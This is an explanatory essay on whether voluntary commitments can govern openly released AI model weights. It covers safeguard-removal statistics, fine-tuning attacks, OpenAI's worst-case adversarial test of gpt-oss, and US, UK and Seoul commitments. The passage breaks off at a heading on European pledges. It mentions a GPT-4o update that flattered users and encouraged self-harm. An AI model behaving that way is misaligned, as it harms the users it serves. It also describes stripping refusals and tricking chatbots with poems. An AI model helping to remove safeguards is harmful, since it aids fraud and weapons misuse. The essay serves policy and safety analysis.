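# Can voluntary commitments govern openly released generative AI models?

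## Open models, voluntary commitments and the dispute between them

A generative AI model produces text, images, sound, video, code or other content. Most people use such models through a service, such as a chat website, while the model stays on computers that the developer controls. Some developers publish the model, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have relied heavily on public promises by AI companies to manage the risks of generative models. Critics argue that these promises do little about the risks of published models. Other researchers think that promises and good practice are the right approach, and that legal restrictions on developers would do more harm than they prevent.

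### Weights and the range of release

The part of a model that matters most here is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's calculations turn an input into a useful output. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. But the weights are files, so copying them is cheap. Anyone who has the files can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. The result is a derivative model.

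Developers also use fine-tuning, for example to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals, together with filters on a service's inputs and outputs, make up a model's safeguards. Someone who later obtains the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out a scale with several intermediate arrangements between a secret model and a fully public one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale with seven levels (the example of a fully open model in the last row is Solaiman's).

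| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software, through a programming interface (API) | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to their needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
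| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study how the developer built the model | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, without limits on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

For governance, the important distinction is between offering fine-tuning through an API and releasing the weights. A developer can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model as long as every request passes through its service, but it cannot do any of this for copies on other people's machines.

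Some developers have tried to make open release less abrupt by opening a model in stages and studying the effects between stages. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, which it released in four sizes over nine months. Stability AI began in a similar way with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered hosted access. A developer can also restrict downloads to approved people. Solaiman considers this an unreliable technical barrier because approved people can pass the files on.

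Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues estimated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight data-centre chips, costing $200,000 or more upfront. Small models derived from DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, ran on a personal computer. People can rent the hardware they lack, but a model's size still affects who benefits from its release and who can misuse it.

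### Open-weight and open-source

News reports and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI much more strictly. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list Pythia and OLMo among the models that qualify, and Llama, Mixtral and Granite among those that do not.

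Some open model licences, such as Meta's for Llama, restrict what users may do with the model, though such terms can be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence explicitly prohibited.

The distinction matters because the benefits and risks of openness depend on different components. Misusing a model requires only its weights, but finding out why it is biased, or whether its developer tested it properly, also requires the data and the evaluation code. In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) examined 45 influential language models released between 2019 and 2024. Roughly half had open weights, but developers usually withheld the training data and, even more often, the code and data used in their safety evaluations.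 A typical open-weight release therefore gives people everything they need to misuse the model but only part of what outsiders need to scrutinize it.

### Promises, laws and codes of practice

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. The best-known example dates from July 2023, when the White House announced promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), contains eight undertakings, including promises to have insiders and outsiders attack the models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to guard unreleased weights against theft, and to publish reports on what new models can and cannot do. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

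A binding rule is a legal duty that carries a penalty and applies whether or not the company agrees. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest example. Binding rules do not always last longer than promises. President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed reporting requirements on developers of advanced AI, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

A code of practice combines voluntary commitment with legal duty. Companies choose whether to sign it, and signing is one way to show that they meet a duty set by law. Companies that don't sign still have that duty. The EU's code for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, works this way.

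### What the critics argue

The dispute is mostly about four kinds of harm. Image models can produce sexual pictures of real people without their consent, and Solaiman and colleagues note that minors have been among both the users and the victims of apps made for this. Language models can help attackers find and exploit software flaws, and can write personalised scams in bulk. They may also make biological weapons easier to develop.

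The critics' case against relying on promises has five steps. Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, supply most of them.

1. Release cannot be undone: once people have copied the weights, nobody can recall every copy.
2. The promises contain little about release. They deal with testing and with protecting secret weights, and they offer no rule for deciding whether to publish.
3. Nobody independent checks whether companies keep them.
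4. Many developers who release models never signed.
5. Therefore promises alone leave the problem of open release unsolved.

Hardly anyone disputes that harm from open weights can be irrevocable. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), 18 people from AI companies, universities and civil society accepted this, despite having started from quite different positions. Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the July 2023 announcement of voluntary commitments gave no details on how companies should decide whether to release weights intentionally. They were not surprised, since Meta had published some of its most advanced models while most of the other signatories were reluctant to do so.

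Outsiders cannot verify that a company follows its own safety framework, or that the framework works. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, which released its most advanced models of early 2025 without publishing an assessment against its framework. Even if one developer considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can release a similar one with minimal evaluation. This problem has since become more important because most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

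The argument supports only the modest conclusion that voluntary commitments alone cannot govern openly released models. No statute could make a released file recallable either. The existing commitments do not address release and lack outside checks, but companies could fix both problems by agreeing on a danger level above which they would not publish and by admitting auditors. The missing signatories are harder to deal with, since a promise binds only those who make it, though national laws are similarly limited by borders.

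The argument also assumes that published models add enough danger to need governing. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already make possible. In mid-2024 Bateman and colleagues knew of no compelling evidence that any major AI company had released an open model that it clearly should have withheld, though they called this judgement tentative. Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that the models are safe, and that waiting for proof of harm could be a serious mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many releases, each adding an acceptable marginal risk, can together add a great deal of risk.

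Few of the parties want open release to stop. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a developer opens a model further as it demonstrates safety. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that when the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models in July 2026, most of the AI industry backed an open letter against the idea. Anthropic did not sign, but it also said it opposed a blanket ban. The parties disagree about which models need restraint before release and who should impose it.

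### The case for voluntary practice

Eiras and colleagues, by contrast, write that many of the risks of open-source models can be "largely mitigated with voluntary ...", and they insist that these practices stay voluntary. They ask developers to consult the people a model may affect and to consider whether to build it at all. They also ask developers to publish training and evaluation data, run the best safety tests available at the time, and document the model, with licence restrictions where illicit use is likely. They think the law should punish improper use, but that developers should not be held responsible for what others do with a model unless the model as built encourages misuse, or the developers had reason to think the model or its training data illegal. The 25 authors fear that regulation and legal uncertainty would suppress a fragile open-source community. Meta, which publishes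 model weights, paid for travel and helped with logistics, but had no editorial input.

They argue that closed models are a poor standard of safety for judging open ones, because users trick closed models into harmful answers, strip their safeguards through commercial fine-tuning services, and sometimes leak their weights. They add that attackers seeking to cause the gravest harms seldom lack information. Building a biological weapon takes controlled materials, equipment and laboratory skill, none of which a model supplies. They weigh what they see as a small added risk against large benefits, including safety research, models adapted to neglected languages, and less concentration of power in a few firms.

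The paper concedes that an open model cannot be rolled back, but predicts that the damage will shrink over time as more capable and better-guarded closed models make old open ones less attractive to attackers. This is one of the paper's weaker arguments, because an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring has a good reason to prefer a downloaded model, even an inferior one.

Much of the authors' case for open models depends on how capable they expected models to be. They divided the future into stages by capability and adoption, without dates. In the near term, people explore existing technology. In the mid term, they adopt it widely and scale it up along a predictable curve, without a radical improvement in capability. Dramatically greater capabilities come only in the long term. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), the conference paper from which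 the longer one grew, makes the case only for the first two stages. The longer paper extends it to human-level AI on other grounds, chiefly that open models would speed up research on controlling AI and keep power dispersed. The authors call this discussion highly speculative.

For the near and mid term, they assumed that open models performed worse than closed ones, and that the most open performed worst. They considered catastrophic risks no substantial concern, given the limited capabilities of existing models. They also assumed that open models added little to the danger of cyberattack, since there was no evidence that AI could discover "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. They thought AI helped even less in biology, but allowed that progress might change their view of both fields.

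The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. The lag in cyber capabilities is only four to seven months, according to a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that Hedlin cites. Reports of criminals and other attackers using AI have become more frequent and more detailed. Several developers have added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If the lag holds, open-weight models may have comparable abilities within about a year, and anyone who has the weights can remove such safeguards.

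Much of the case still holds, since closed models still leak and can still be tricked, anyone trying to make a poison still needs a laboratory, and regulation still has costs. But the claim that voluntary practice is enough depended on the marginal risk being small, which can no longer be assumed for cyberattacks or biological misuse. Some opponents of restrictions do not rely on voluntary commitments either. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives users to unmonitored channels. He proposes combining controls built into computer chips, legal liability and international institutions.

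### Four tests

Both camps make claims about what an instrument can achieve for downloadable models, and four questions make those claims comparable.

- **Does it address release?** A promise to guard secret weights or to label AI-made images may be worth having and still leave a developer free to publish anything.
- **Is it kept?** This is a matter of compliance, and of whether anyone outside the company is able to tell.
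- **Does it cover those who matter?** Coverage has to include the developers of the most capable open models, wherever they are, and may have to include the makers of derivative models and the hosting platforms, such as Hugging Face, that store models for download.
- **Does it still act once copies are out?** Testing before release can keep a dangerous model from appearing. After release, only measures aimed at platforms, users or the wider world have any purchase.

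Binding law has to pass the same tests. The threat of a penalty may improve compliance, but it cannot recall files that people have already downloaded, and a statute can fail to cover open release or foreign developers as easily as a voluntary commitment can. Gomes gives an example from European law, which places duties on those who modify a model only when the modification is significant, even though removing safeguards takes almost no computing power. A commitment can also work without a law behind it. If a platform promises to remove models altered for harmful purposes, and does so promptly, copies become harder for casual users to find.

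## What a developer can and cannot control after release

Someone on a cybercrime forum wanted to use an AI model for scam phone calls and asked how to get around its safeguards. Another user recommended software that strips the safeguards from open-weight models. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a National Public Radio report, describes the exchange. Such a fraudster faces very different obstacles with a closed model than with an open one.

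### One misuse attempt, followed twice

A fraudster needs an account to use a closed service, and the provider can check who its customers are and turn some away. If the fraudster asks for a script that impersonates a bank, the model may refuse, and separate filters may block the request or the answer. If both fail, the provider can still monitor traffic and suspend an account that produces hundreds of bank scripts. If other people use the same trick, the developer can patch the model or the filters for every user at once. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back to an earlier version in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

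These controls often fail. WYSU reports that people have got harmful requests past chatbots by phrasing them as poems, and have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence. A suspended fraudster can open another account. But after each failure, the provider can still try something else.

With a downloaded copy, most of these steps disappear.

| Control | Closed service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
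| Account checks | The provider can vet customers | The developer can vet people who download from its own page, but not those who get a copy elsewhere |
| Refusals | The user can only try to talk the model round | The user can alter the weights so that the model stops refusing |
| Filters | The provider runs them on every request and answer | The user can leave them off |
| Monitoring | The provider can look for patterns of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
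| Suspension | The provider can close the account | There is no account to close |
| Patching | A fix reaches everyone at once | A fix reaches only those who choose to download the new version |
| Withdrawal | Access ends | Existing copies keep working |

Refusals are the only safeguard in the table that comes with the downloaded weights. If OpenAI found a fault like GPT-4o's in its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it could publish a corrected version but could not replace the copies already in use. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

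Developers can sometimes keep some control after release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that people can also run open models through specialised hosting companies. Those companies know which models they run, so a developer could work with them to watch for misuse. The developer can't do this when people run the model on their own machines. But running a model locally also keeps data private, which is part of what makes open models useful in fields such as healthcare and finance, where organisations may be unable to send confidential data to an AI company.

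### How often and how cheaply people remove safeguards

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, identifies 3,471 language models on Hugging Face that people had altered to remove their safeguards, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counts 8,164 copies that users had compressed to run on ordinary computers. About 89 new altered models appeared each month until October 2025. The rate then rose to about 338 a month, after new software automated most of the work. These numbers are approximate because 10a Labs used a language model to classify the files and did not check its judgements against human ones. WYSU reports a similar trend for models altered with one popular technique. Hugging Face listed about 600 of them in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026.

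Removing safeguards is cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports that one team, using 2024 technology, stripped most of the protections from a large model for less than $200. The head of an AI security company told National Public Radio that by 2026 a laptop costing about $400 was enough, and that the process could take as little as a few minutes.

Altering a model to weaken its safeguards is also effective. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models with unsafe requests on subjects such as fraud and election disinformation. The models complied with 80% of the requests on average, compared with 19% for unaltered models (a preprint of the article gave 74% for the altered ones). In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models altered by retraining answered 78% of harmful requests, compared with 21% for the original models. Özcan and colleagues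 cite research in which seemingly harmless fine-tuning unintentionally weakened safeguards, and standard tests often failed to detect this.

The number of people who use such models is harder to estimate. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 language models without safeguards on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That makes about 179 million downloads, but the total is a poor measure of safeguard removal because the study also counted models that never had safeguards. Seven of the ten most downloaded were original releases from the developers Mistral AI and EleutherAI, and these seven account for about 73 million downloads. Only 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. The number of downloads also differs from the number of users. Sokhansanj notes that the same user may download a model again for each new machine, while Hugging Face has no record of copies that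 people obtain elsewhere.

The evidence of what people build with altered models is better. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models. It classified a quarter as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could serve good or bad ends. Security researchers and police can legitimately use a model that does not refuse, for example to simulate an attack. The developer of one removal tool also objects in principle to a few large companies deciding what a model may say.

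Once an altered model is popular, taking down the original achieves little. Other users had repackaged each popular altered model 2.4 times on average, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models in their study had spread to five other platforms. However, three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so acting against a few redistributors would affect more of the supply than acting against the thousand or more people who make the originals. Even then, copies may remain elsewhere, as 10a Labs reports happened after one of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face.

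### Licences and gated downloads

A developer can still set legal terms in a licence, but many companies ignore them, even though an identifiable company has reason to comply. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on open models without safeguards, mostly for erotic role-play and uncensored chat. Of the 98 models behind these applications, 25 had licences that restricted commercial use, and 25 of the 52 applications were breaking those terms. If businesses that advertise publicly ignore licences, licences are unlikely to stop anonymous fraudsters.

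To enforce a licence, the developer must first discover who is using its model. Lin and colleagues had to inspect network traffic to identify the models behind more than half of the applications they studied, and one application had renamed its models. Developers can hide an identifying mark (a watermark) in a model, but Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as compression and fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable. Statistical tests can show with little effort whether two models share an origin, but tracing the origins of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of such comparisons.

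Gated download, in which people must log in or apply for access, gives the developer a record of who took the files. Kapoor and colleagues cite the March 2023 leak of the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model to show how hard such limits are to enforce. Sokhansanj notes that copies uploaded by other people may not require a login. Gating therefore works best in the first days of a release, when few copies exist elsewhere.

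Some researchers are working on ways for developers to keep more control after release. A developer could publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so that the model works only with the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues point out that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and that constant communication between the two parts slows the model down. Even without these problems, a model that needs the developer's servers is not open-weight in the usual sense. A developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. Casper and colleagues see these arrangements as possible stages on the way to a full release.

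### Building protection into the weights

The developer's remaining option is to make the weights less dangerous before release. Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, so a little further training can bring it out again. Researchers have tried training models to resist alteration and preventing them from learning the dangerous material in the first place.

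Training models to resist fine-tuning has had limited success. Researchers measure resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a model can withstand, where each step adjusts the weights slightly in response to a small batch of examples. Researchers who propose new methods often report that their models withstand thousands of steps. According to Casper and colleagues, the best of these models withstand only several hundred when other teams attack them, and greater resistance tends to reduce general knowledge and fluency.

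In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the other remedy, removing dangerous material from the training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which is small by current standards. They trained one on the full collection of text and others on collections from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. A simple program flagged documents containing two or more suspicious terms. One version of the method discarded everything flagged, while another used a second program to rescue harmless documents from part of the collection. The stricter version removed 8 to 9% of all documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

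The team tested the models on biology questions that serve as a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge. On the harder form of the test, in which a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not decline. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models still resisted this retraining after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid the best rival method, had no effect on them.

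However, a filtered model could answer the questions well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, as a web search might. Adding circuit breaking, the rival method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented this. But no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Teaching the models false information about biological threats did not help, and it often made the filtered models better at the test.

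How much this failure counts against filtering depends partly on how much the model adds for an attacker who already has the right documents. The paper observes that such an attacker could simply read them, so the model may add little. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less convincing where a capable model can combine many documents and explain them to a novice. The paper also acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost, and Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack costs perhaps tens of dollars. Finding good training material may be the greater obstacle, since the harmless stand-in questions and documents alone cost more than $200,000 to produce.

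Casper and colleagues reviewed later work in 2026 and concluded that filtering out a whole scientific field can give durable protection, but filtering out a narrow topic, or text that displays a bad attitude such as toxicity, does not. It is unclear whether filtering would help with cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering would not hinder phone fraud, since a model needs no specialist knowledge to write a convincing script.

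Developers report little use of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025. The documents for six families mentioned removing unsafe data, usually briefly, and none mentioned training the model to resist alteration. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after someone had altered it for harm. Developers may have done more than they reported.

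### OpenAI's worst-case test

Most developers test the version of a model they intend to publish. This can be misleading for an open-weight model, because a refusal counts as a safe answer even though anyone can modify the model to stop refusing. OpenAI therefore tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. For biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

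In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, and gave them tools such as a web browser. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", and with three leading Chinese open-weight models.

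The training improved the model considerably in biology, partly because it no longer refused to answer. But the altered model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and fell far short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The training achieved little in cybersecurity, where neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either field, and the company released it.

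Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the Chinese models for harm, so their comparison with other open models probably underestimated those models and overstated the danger added by gpt-oss. Their estimate of the worst case is less reliable. They acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were basic, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biological material OpenAI had filtered out. They found no sign that this filtering had weakened the model. That result does not contradict the success of the more thorough filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because OpenAI had only halved the text from several biological sources and applied an older filter for hazardous content.

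A more basic weakness is that OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the result. Outsiders could not repeat the exercise exactly because it relied on the company's own training methods and some private data. The finding also applies only to the attacks available in 2025. If someone invents a better way to enhance gpt-oss, OpenAI cannot withdraw the model.

Despite these faults, the test is a good example of a voluntary practice designed for open release. OpenAI tested the altered model that an attacker would use, did so while it could still decide not to publish, and described the method so that others could adopt it. A commitment to do the same would be far more relevant to open models than a promise to guard secret weights. It would also need to specify what happens when a model fails the test. By the time OpenAI released gpt-oss, it had already treated a closed product,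 ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach that level if progress continues, and write that safe releases will then probably require new methods.

### Measuring marginal risk

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues had proposed a method for assessing it in February 2024. The group of 25 included many academics, as well as employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, all of which have an interest in open models. They applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six gave incomplete evidence that open models add to the risk.

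The method has six steps. One of the paper's examples is using AI to find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. Here individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to search software for flaws.
2. **Describe the existing risk without open models.** Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, some of them free. They also had a natural advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders must deal with all of them.
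3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations protect their systems in layers, search for flaws themselves and pay outsiders to report them.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. A closed service could monitor its users, but it would struggle to tell an attacker's request from a defender's, so it was not clearly safer.
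5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.** Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The authors assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

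A six-step risk assessment found that the marginal risk of open models was low in one case. When applied to sexual images of real people, the same steps showed that open models already posed a considerable marginal risk.

The method is mainly useful for showing people who disagree which step they disagree about. It is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

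For software vulnerabilities, the answers to several steps have changed since 2024. WYSU reports that by May 2026 the most advanced closed models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were becoming good at finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. Open models follow within months. An open model with these abilities would give attackers much more than the older tools in step 2 do. The comparison with closed services in step 4 also changes. A provider may still be unable to tell an attacker's request from a defender's, but it can check who is asking, and this check matters more when the model can do more damage.

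The case for low risk now depends mostly on steps 5 and 6. While the best models remain closed, defenders who can use them have time to find and repair flaws before open models catch up. Security researchers told National Public Radio that companies using closed models may still have the advantage. But this period is short, and it helps only organisations with access to those models and the staff to act on what they find. The marginal risk of an open release in this field is therefore no longer low by default, but depends on how far the model exceeds existing open ones and how much repair work defenders have done by the time it is released.

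Assessments of the risk of biological misuse have also risen. When Kapoor and colleagues wrote their paper, two recent studies had found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. Less than eighteen months later, OpenAI was treating one of its products as potentially able to help novices carry out such an attack.

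The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small marginal risks can accumulate, and rising capability also makes this more dangerous. Each developer can correctly point out that a similar model is already available. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the marginal risk, even though their own comparison with existing open models favoured release.

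## What the American, British and European commitments say about open release

None of the main commitments that governments have obtained from AI companies since 2023 requires a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, and most do not mention the deliberate publication of weights. They do include promises to test new models, and a defender of the voluntary approach can argue that a promise to test every public release covers open releases too. Whether that argument holds depends on the wording of each commitment, especially on which models it applies to.

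### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies agreed to the first set of commitments on 21 July 2023. The Biden administration's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* describes them as only a first step towards binding obligations. The eight commitments differ greatly in their effect on models whose weights a company publishes.

| Commitment | Effect on a model with published weights |
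|---|---|
| 1. Red-team new models, with insiders and outsiders | Applies before a major public release, if the model is within scope |
| 2. Share information about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards | Other developers can learn from attacks on a published model before they release their own |
| 3. Protect proprietary and unreleased weights | Ends when the company publishes |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Outsiders can report flaws, but a fix reaches only people who download the new version |
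| 5. Mark AI-made sound and images | Someone who runs the model can leave out a marking step that sits in separate code |
| 6. Report on capabilities, limits and safety tests | Applies to significant public releases within scope |
| 7. Prioritise research on bias, privacy and other social risks | No direct effect (some companies made separate pledges on sexual imagery in 2024) |
| 8. Build AI for problems such as climate change and cancer | None |

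Only the third commitment is about weights. The companies promised to let only staff whose jobs require it access the weights, to watch for insider threats, and to store the weights securely to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". These precautions guard against theft and leaks. A company that decides to publish its weights has sanctioned the release, so it breaks no promise. Ee and O'Brien noticed this gap at the time.

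The commitments did little to restrain open release, as Meta's conduct that week shows. Meta had published Llama 2 on 18 July, three days before the announcement, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. It reported in its paper on the model that more than 350 people had taken part in red-teaming. Meta could therefore publish the weights of its best language model and sign the commitments in the same week without inconsistency.

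The testing promise would not have covered Llama 2 anyway, because of the scope clause. Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. In its Llama 2 paper, Meta acknowledged a large gap between the model and GPT-4.

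It is unclear how the word "current" applies to later models. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and open models passed it as they improved. If the threshold rises as the industry advances, an open model is covered only if it outperforms every model already released, including closed ones. Open models have usually trailed the best closed ones, so on this reading the commitments would almost never apply to them. The list of named models suggests a fixed threshold, but the wording is not conclusive.

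The White House's September 2023 version instead covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the committing company has produced. For a company whose best model is open, as Meta's then was, this covers each new flagship. It works less well for a company that keeps its best model closed and releases a weaker one openly. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it already had stronger closed models, so the September wording would not have covered that release. It also would not cover the small models that developers often release alongside a flagship, even though these are the ones people can run on a laptop.

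Eight more companies joined in September, including Stability AI, IBM and Nvidia, all of which publish models. Apple joined the following July, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The September text is slightly looser for all these companies. Testers need to consider the listed dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the developer of an open model has little control over how others use it. Neither version lists what a model can do after someone fine-tunes it.

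Even for a model within scope, the commitments leave unclear what a company should do about a bad test result. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that they did not explain how red-teaming would inform deployment decisions. A company did not have to brief its senior staff on the results before they decided, and outside experts were not guaranteed to see the final version of a model. The sixth commitment comes closest to addressing this, since it requires companies to publish the results of tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". The phrase implies that somebody judges whether the model is fit, but a company could publish a poor result together with the model and still meet the commitment.

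Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to develop shared safety practices. Meta, the signatory with the most experience publishing advanced models, was not a founding member.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government asked to test models itself. At its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a group of governments and leading AI companies, including Meta and the French developer Mistral AI, agreed that governments should take part in testing new frontier models before and after deployment. The agreement gave governments no right of access and set no rule for what should follow a bad result. For an open-weight model, only testing before deployment can change what people receive.

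The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, come closest to a rule on release. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Several, including Meta, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, publish model weights. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

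The Seoul commitments do not mention open release, and their references to weights, like those in the American commitments, concern unreleased ones. But publishing a model's weights is deploying it in any ordinary sense of the word, so the promise about thresholds should apply.

A company that offers a model as a service can count its filters, account checks and monitoring among the measures that keep risk below its threshold. To apply the threshold properly before releasing the same model for download, it would have to exclude these measures and assume that some users will remove the model's refusals too. The Seoul text supports this approach, because companies must assess risk based on how they deploy a model and how it could foreseeably be misused. Thousands of altered models have appeared on Hugging Face, so the removal of safeguards is plainly foreseeable. The same model could therefore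 be below a company's threshold as a service and above it as a download.

A harder problem is that a developer may discover that a model is over a threshold only after publishing it. The companies also promised to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, but a developer can do little about a published model except warn people. A cautious company would therefore publish only models that were well below its threshold, but the commitments do not include such a margin.

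The commitments leave room for a developer to write a real rule on release. Under its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta would not release a model that it rated "high" risk, meaning that it would significantly help someone towards a catastrophic outcome, and would stop developing one that it rated "critical". This suggests that voluntary commitments can address open release, but it also shows their main weakness, because Meta chose the threshold and would decide whether a model had crossed it. Under the Seoul text, companies should take advice from governments and others "as appropriate", and may change their approach if they publicly explain why.

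At Seoul, the companies limited the commitments to frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. An open model several months behind the best closed model arguably falls outside this definition, regardless of what it can do. Companies can apply their frameworks more widely, and Meta's thresholds concerned what a model could do, not how it ranked against other models.

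Britain has been slow to back these promises with legislation. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025.

### The European pledges

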